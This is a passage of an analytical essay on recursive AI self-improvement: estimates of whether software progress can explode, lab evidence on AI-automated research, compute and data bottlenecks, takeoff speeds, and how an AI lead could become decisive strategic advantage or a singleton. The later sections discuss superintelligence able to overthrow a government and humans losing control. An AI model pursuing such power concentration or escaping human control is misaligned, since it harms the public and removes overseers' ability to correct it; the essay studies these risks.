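Each input to these figures is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more useful result. At the central estimates, cutting the returns to efficiency by 6% would prevent an explosion.

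### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the research each model assumes AI does. In the standard model, a 10% gain in efficiency is equivalent to adding 10% more researchers, because all the researchers are AI. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the same gain currently adds only about 6% to research effort. The two results are therefore compatible, since the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but strong enough once AI does nearly all the work, if r is then above 1.

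Tadepalli's model lies between the two, since AI takes over more tasks as it improves but always leaves a few to people, who can therefore hold back an explosion. But the model omits full automation and AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, both of which could make an explosion easier. A weak superintelligence might well have such judgement, so the model is better suited to the period before superintelligence than to the period after it.

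Davidson and Houlden also used data on savings in the compute needed for training, while Tadepalli relied mainly on savings in the compute needed to run a finished model. Tadepalli's data are closer to what the equation requires, because L is the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The best estimate is that the compute needed to run a model falls about 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of using freely downloadable models that reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science. But this estimate covers only a short period and few models.

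Tadepalli also gave some weight to an estimate at the other extreme, about 9% a year. It comes from a study that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. By that study's count, efficiency rose almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the gains that didn't depend on larger training runs came to only 2.6-fold. This is a serious problem for any forecast that holds compute fixed. If most past improvements helped only because developers kept building bigger models, progress with the same chips could be far slower than the history suggests.

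Measuring this quantity better would help more than anything else. In Tadepalli's simulations, 85% of the runs in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with none in the slowest fifth. The evidence does not settle whether r is above 1, and all the central estimates are close enough to 1 that I consider either answer plausible.

### What the laboratories report

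AI companies have the best evidence on how far the loop has already gone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better. The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a poll of 130 of the company's research staff in March, and Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower.

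AI does best on tasks where a test can score the result automatically. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times cheaper. But the comparison with the human researcher is fair, and AI is clearly ahead on this kind of work.

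Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

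Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These rates don't show superhuman judgement, because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

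An outside assessment suggests a smaller overall effect. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That is much less than eightfold or even fourfold, though the three figures have different starting points. More chips and staff could also account for part of the doubling. Outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

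In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that improvements in design (algorithmic progress) have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world when they came out, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

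This matters for the estimates of r. Outside researchers usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement extra compute can't explain. If they overestimated the compute, they underestimated algorithmic progress, and r might be higher than they thought. But they may also have underestimated how fast research effort grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing that quickly, r could be lower, because more effort went into the same progress. Kaplan also still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, so the success of better algorithms doesn't show that algorithms could keep improving without more chips.

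Forecasters have been cautious about a large acceleration. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Both forecasts predate most of the evidence above. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. He works at a company trying to build such systems, which gives him better information and perhaps a bias.

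If the loop does take off, it may improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could become far better at making training cheaper without becoming much better at running a business or negotiating with a government. Such an AI would be a strong superintelligence in some fields and a weak one, or none at all, in others. It might still discover a more general way of learning, which would quickly close the gap between its stronger and weaker abilities.

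### One new idea instead of many small ones

The growth model assumes a long series of improvements, each a little harder than the last. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by contrast, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he believes that today's language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. He expects that somebody will eventually discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that AI based on it will go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

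Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The genome is small, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very complicated. Evolution changed the brain's design little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with that same design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. People also learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

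Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind and run it at human speed. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, implies millions of person-years. The AI wouldn't need to improve itself, because people could do the remaining work before most of the world noticed that anything had changed.

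Critics reply that technologies with huge commercial value rarely make such jumps. If a much better method were within reach, somebody would probably have found a crude version already, and companies would be improving it step by step. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare but cites exceptions including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Only the chain reaction resembles what he has in mind, since wheels on suitcases changed only travel. The history of AI also supports his critics. Favaro and Clark count the Transformer among the field's few "eureka" ideas and note that such ideas arrive years apart, with mostly gradual progress in between.

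Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a valuable problem that had stayed unsolved for no obvious reason. Its proof in November 2026 partly supports his case by showing that a problem can stay unsolved for well over a century and then be solved suddenly. But Claude helped with the proof, which weakens his claim that language models would only be useful tools, like earlier software, in the search for a new kind of AI. A later model could plausibly help find the learning method that Byrnes expects. The sudden jump would then be one step in the loop, probably a very large one.

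The brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible, which is a good reason not to assume that improvements will run out soon. But it is much less informative about how hard the method is to find, because decades of brain research have not revealed it. Byrnes admits that the estimates of one graphics card and 30 person-years are guesses, so a forecast shouldn't depend on them.

Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence once the method became known. If he were right, watching a few giant data centres would do little to control AI. Power could still be concentrated, because whoever found the method first could have a superintelligence before anyone else knew there was a race, and a company that already owned a million AI chips could run far more copies than a small laboratory as soon as it learned the method.

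## What could slow or stop the acceleration

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. The standard growth model leaves out this constraint. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could run short, including compute for experiments, compute for training, and data. About half of Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion, but they also leave out both kinds of compute, and so assume that neither runs short.

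### Experiments need compute

Compute and labour can partly replace each other. A researcher with few chips can think harder about which experiment to run, while one with plenty can try everything. Economists often describe such a pair of inputs with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits progress no matter how much of the other is available.

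Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (α = 0.5) and compute is held at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches a limit of 0.5^(1/ρ). That limit is 2^5, or 32, for ρ = −0.2 and 2 for ρ = −1. The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of the starting pace.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
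| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 from American manufacturing and argued that a shortage of compute would soon end any software-only explosion. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than six times. Progress would then slow as new ideas became harder to find.

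Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other in AI research itself. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The firms bought so much more compute per employee that the two inputs look like good substitutes. The estimate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which implies that limited compute would not put a ceiling on the speed of research.

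But firms may need to test ideas for giant models on nearly giant ones, and the cost of such tests rose faster than researchers' pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated from the same data that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments. Their estimate fell slightly outside the range the theory allows, though this could be chance.

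The two results are very far apart, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments a firm can run never changes, so the data contain no information about how firms respond to such a change. The ratio may also be far off. According to the estimate cited earlier, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year, and experiments took most of the rest.

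Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in factories. The factory studies typically cover only about a twofold variation in labour per machine, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Firms also take years to reorganize around a new mix of inputs, but fast-thinking AI might do so in days or weeks.

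Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter and that the number that can be run stays fixed. Forethought points out that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. Josephson (2025) has a good answer in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*: the experiments that leading laboratories call small have grown as well, to dozens or hundreds of top chips, which is probably enough to show whether an idea will work at full size. If a laboratory's stock of chips stopped growing, its small experiments would stop growing too.

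Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This is an informed intuition, based mainly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. Those conversations made it seem implausible that progress would top out at less than ten times today's speed. If the guess is right, compute would hold back the later stages of an explosion much more than the beginning. In the table, the first tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress two- or threefold whatever ρ is, which supports this. But with a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0, so the shortage of compute might matter earlier than Forethought suggests. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

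### Some designs pay off only at large scale

A shortage of compute can also reduce the benefit of a good idea, because some gains in efficiency depend on larger training runs. Without those gains, efficiency rose only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to the estimate in the last section from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models and removed modern components to see how much each contributed, and found that most made little difference.

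The exception was the Transformer itself. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to balance model size and training data better, which improved efficiency another 3.7-fold at that scale. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

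Most of the apparent progress may therefore come from two ideas whose benefits grew as developers built bigger models, rather than from a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large modern models. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

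Ideas that help mainly at large scale are also hard to recognize. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019. Researchers first tried it mainly on models too small to run short of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew. In Josephson's tests on a small version of GPT-2, combining three improvements that work at any size cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. A laboratory that couldn't add chips might discard the next such idea because it looked useless in small tests.

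In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI took this evidence seriously but noted that the experiments were tiny. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trends to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any they carried out. A revised version of their paper lowers the estimated total gain from almost 7,000-fold to 3,360-fold, which suggests how uncertain the extrapolation is.

The essay also offers a competing explanation, that much of the progress came from better training data. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data can explain this more easily than scale can. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models fit this too. If data matter most, AI researchers could keep making better practice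 tasks without a bigger computer. Even so, the essay leans towards strong compute bottlenecks and gives about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year, near the low end of Forethought's range for nearly the same event.

The developer of a weak superintelligence would already own one of the world's largest collections of chips, so a new design that helps only at that scale would help immediately. With fixed hardware, the developer would lose only the kind of progress that comes from applying old ideas to bigger models. That may have been most of past progress, but this doesn't show that another idea as good as the Transformer is out of reach.

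### Each improvement takes time

AI systems improve in steps, because a better training method helps only after somebody has trained a model with it. The growth equations instead treat progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with the next. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the improved one it helps to build the "generation time". The generation time determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date by which the curve would become infinitely high.

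Suppose that ability starts at 2 and that each round adds the square of its current value. In a continuous model (dA/dt = A²), ability would become infinite halfway through the first round. If improvement instead comes in separate three-month rounds, ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and is above three million after a year. It remains finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

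An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, with ability growing without bound over those rounds. Suppose that the first round takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 months. If the second round instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. There is then no asymptote, however much each round adds.

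Growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote even in a continuous model. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, the equation behind the case in the last section where each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Its solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so if A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This kind of growth is rare among continuous models, but Ord shows that strong feedback normally produces it once each round takes a minimum amount of time.

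Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites its own harness, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's best chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could go far by themselves, because the model inside the harness stays the same. More efficient training could shorten the longer loops, but only if developers give up some of the improvement they could have made to the model. A developer whose efficiency doubles can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't do both in full.

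Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first people do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then finally levels off as improvements run out. It could level off far below any ultimate limit on intelligence, for example because there is too little training data or because neural networks can't do better.

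A few months of measurements would not show how such a process will end. If ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the growth rate would be rising, but the same pattern could continue forever without an asymptote. Generation times would be more informative, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report them.

The argument about control does not depend on infinite growth. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would already fit a decade of progress into each year. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in research labour produces about that speed-up at ρ = −0.2. Governments and rivals could therefore have very little time to respond even if compute is short and there is a minimum generation time.

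### Progress may stay where computers can check the answers

The loop could also run at full speed but improve only some abilities. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that performance may level off on other tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. That length could become infinite if the AI were perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, even if it didn't match people in general.

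Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research would produce this sort of lopsided system. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In Reed's view, AI gets good at what it can practise, and most work leaves no record to practise on. Programmers leave behind code, which is the work itself, but negotiators leave at best a description of what they did. Reed compares learning from such descriptions to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

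A lack of data could slow the acceleration. AI might get around this by learning from far less data, but Reed answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. AI could also practise in simulations, but it would need to know whether they were accurate. Automatic feedback can differ from human judgement, as on SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as which of two new products customers will prefer.

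The best reply is that a system could leave the data centre with gaps in its knowledge and learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without varied real problems to test it on. This is the weakest step in the argument, because programming, mathematics, games and simulated robots already provide a wide variety of problems, and a computer can measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar one. Byrnes's point about the brain also applies, since people learn to drive although cars played no part in human evolution. The leading developers also already have many business customers, some of whom may let them learn from what goes wrong.

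Reed's view fits the AI of late 2026 well, which can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't meet the standard for an office employee. It is less convincing as a forecast. Reed cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as also thinking that AI needs wide use in the economy to become superintelligent. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he still thinks poor learning ability makes today's models less productive at work.

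Narrow gains might also be enough to make a system dangerous. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, invented the now standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argued that even a system that had learned everything inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. A system could presumably reach that point while still mediocre at many ordinary jobs.

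### Loops that produce more chips

If software progress stalls for lack of compute, AI could help supply more. Forethought describes two loops beyond software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build and run the factories. In the table, "room for growth" is how many times effective compute could multiply before reaching physical limits.

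| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration, alone | Chance together with the loops above | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | – | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 75% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10^5 |

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate in the end. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, so any improvement in their design makes growth speed up, provided that raw materials don't run short. Chip technology also has a strong record, with computing power per dollar doubling about five times for each doubling of research effort. These odds leave out regulation and war, so the true chances of acceleration are lower.

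The estimate that software could improve by a factor of 10^12 is the least certain. Forethought assumed that the first AI to match top experts would need 10^29 operations of training, about 100,000 times what a human brain uses to learn, and guessed that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If 10^26 were enough to match top experts, the AI would be only 100 times less efficient than the brain, and software could improve by a factor of 10^9 instead of 10^12. Even a billionfold improvement would be enormous, so physical limits are unlikely to stop a weak superintelligence early on.

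Forethought finds three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, better software and chip designs are not enough to drive the acceleration, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by about a thousandfold, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its improvement then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for chips. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then finds ways to build chip factories much faster.

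The bumpy scenario best fits the evidence on compute and scale. It would give governments more time before the most extreme capabilities arrived, but the first jump could still happen too fast for them to respond.

### Abrupt or gradual takeoff

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone built an AI able to transform the world, somebody would build a slightly worse one that was already very valuable, and companies would invest heavily in it.

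Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, expected the economy to grow at its normal rate until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". His main evidence was that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery humans have, but haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon. Byrnes's case for a simple core of intelligence relies on much the same comparison. Yudkowsky also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from having much economic effect, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

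Christiano had anticipated the point about chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting for animals that could build rockets, whereas AI developers aim for useful abilities and should therefore find the intermediate stages. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a large and general gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

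Since 2021, AI has become useful step by step, and companies spent huge sums on it long before it could do most jobs, largely as Christiano expected. But the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years, and Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that, unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that happened, his forecast about the economy would be wrong even though AI had improved gradually, because steady progress in the laboratory can look abrupt to everyone else.

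The current disagreement is more about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Yet even Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two agreed that their probabilities aren't far apart, and that on either estimate society urgently needs a workable plan.

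## When a technical lead becomes power over everyone else

A tenfold speed-up in research would leave rivals little time to respond, but how much that matters depends on what the leader could then do to them. In the extreme case, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book, which is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable an actor "to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this advantage may still be too cautious or too decent to use it, or may try and fail.

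If it succeeded, the result would be a singleton, a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Countries could also form one by agreement, without anyone holding a decisive advantage. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have kept combining into larger units. A breakthrough in AI could produce one much sooner, since the leader could use its technology to stop anyone else from catching up.

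### Four kinds of lead

Arguments about dominance usually start from a lead in time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position, and end with usable power, which is what the leader can force others to do. Two other kinds of lead fall in between. One is capability, or how much better the leader's system is, and the other is resources, such as chips, money and factories. An actor can be ahead in one of these four and behind in another. For example, if a company's AI is four times as efficient as a rival's but the rival has four times as many chips, the two can run equally large teams of AI researchers.

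More capable AI also has to be deployed outside the data centre before it counts for much in a war. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems faster than America does. If smuggled chips and stolen technology kept the gap to one or two years, China might still win. The plan is sensible if AI improves steadily, but it would be terrible in an intelligence explosion, which, according to the post, the Chinese don't really expect.

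A big enough technical lead can win a war. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To dominate a country that does, the leader would have to prevent it from retaliating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. AI might achieve a monopoly by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing an effective missile defence. The United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War without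 coming close to an effective system. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) argues that nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to keep the threat of retaliation credible. Nobody can be confident about this, because it depends on what an AI far better than any human weapons designer could invent.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, and one follows the same path as the other six months behind. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every three months, the leader is two doublings ahead and gets four times as much out of each chip. If the leader then automates its research and progresses ten times faster, its efficiency doubles about every nine days. Over six months at that speed, it doubles 20 times, which is about a millionfold increase.

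The follower takes six months to reach the same threshold at the old pace, then speeds up too. The table counts doublings from the follower's starting point and assumes that no improvement is possible after the 32nd doubling.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 times |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 2,000 times |
| 6 | 22 | 2 | 1 million times |
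| 9 | 32 | 12 | 1 million times |
| 12 | 32 | 22 | 1,000 times |
| 15 | 32 | 32 | none |

The follower remains six months behind until the end. Its disadvantage in efficiency grows enormously over the first half-year, then stays the same once both companies are doubling at the same rate. It catches up only because the leader runs out of improvements to make.

For about nine months, though, the leader is more than a thousand times as efficient. With a lower ceiling, its advantage would be smaller and wouldn't last as long. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, rapid progress makes software only about a thousand times better, or ten doublings. If progress then stopped completely, the leader would reach the limit in less than three months, when it was about 600 times as efficient as the follower. The follower would reach the limit six months later.

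Progress may not speed up tenfold if experiments run short of compute. But even at five times the old pace, a six-month lead would amount to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase.

The ceiling also helps the follower only if the leader lets the follower reach it. Nine months is too short to build chip factories and probably too short to equip an army with new weapons, but it's long enough to break into a rival's computers or buy up the chips the rival needs. The danger of a temporary lead depends heavily on how much the leader can do with software alone.

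### Whether a gradual takeoff can produce dominance

The leader in this example speeds up all at once. Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), using historical cases, that one actor could also come to dominate after a gradual takeoff. He restated the argument more carefully in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where a soft takeoff means something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

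For much of history, a technological lead of 30 years was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but it probably has been since the Industrial Revolution. If the lead required shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a lead of four months to three years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that size are fairly common, so the leader would only have to keep one for a few years.

An obvious objection is that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that rivals then had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy, whereas a single company might only have to keep its secrets for a few years or months. A commenter added that Britain, with the most populous empire in history, had come fairly close to taking over the world.

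Kokotajlo then found that he had also confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower finds 30 a year, the follower is three years behind. If the follower starts finding 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months behind, and the leader would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

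Whether the leader can collect that many depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader and its rival are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart, just as the companies in the table remain six months apart. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rival can use those ideas too. The leader's advantage in capability then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks a lot.

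Kokotajlo concluded that dominance is less likely the more projects contribute to a takeoff. He still thought a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably achieve it, but this figure is a guess.

The correction may also go too far. Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas. If it does, it wouldn't matter that the lead in time had shrunk. Kokotajlo admitted that the model was "a bit janky" and that there was probably a better one based on ideas. The commenter seems to be right, because a war depends on what each side's weapons can do when it is fought, even if the losing side would have had the same weapons a few months later.

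Christiano, who also expects gradual progress, agreed with part of this. The review quotes him saying "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano didn't think the same of companies. This makes sense, since a company has no army and the government of the country where its data centres are located could use its own army against them. Kokotajlo replied that small organizations often gain control of large ones, and that he was imagining a company taking over the American government from within, which is a different problem from one country defeating another.

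### Which countries would gain

The kind of explosion also affects who ends up with power. If better software alone can drive the explosion, whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms moves fastest. Forethought thinks power could then concentrate in one country, most likely the United States, or even in one company.

If progress also needs better chips, the leader has to work with companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and those countries gain some influence over what it does. If it needs many more factories too, mining, construction and energy also matter. China and the Gulf states could play a large part because they can expand their industries quickly and regulate them lightly. Forethought notes that authoritarian countries might generally have an advantage here, so power could be spread more widely and still be less democratic.

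Suppliers would have the most influence if software progress stalled early. A company that came out of a software explosion with a thousandfold advantage would negotiate with chipmakers from a very strong position, and its AI might find other ways to make chips.

A country that leads in AI might gain power over the others without fighting them. If growth keeps speeding up, the country that is ahead pulls further ahead, whereas if both grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Suppose one country is a year ahead of an otherwise identical one. At 3% annual growth it is 3% richer, and at 100% it is twice as rich. Forethought calculates that the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to outgrow everyone else. For instance, it would probably have to limit sales of its best AI, because foreign customers would use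 it to grow faster too. The calculation doesn't account for other countries using force to stop the leader.

### How followers catch up

Real followers learn a great deal from the leader, whereas the follower in the table learns nothing. Google published the Transformer, and its rivals built on it. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. A rival can also ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. DistilBERT was trained in a similar way, though with full access to the larger model. A company can prevent such copying by using its best system only internally, which it might do anyway if it wanted the system mainly for research.

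A finished model is a set of files, so it can also be stolen. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let someone spy on most AI companies.

In the table, a follower that stole the leader's model in the sixth month would immediately gain 20 doublings. Keeping up afterwards would be harder, because the follower would have to match the leader's research, which takes chips. Even with identical models, American developers could together run about seven times as many copies as Chinese developers could.

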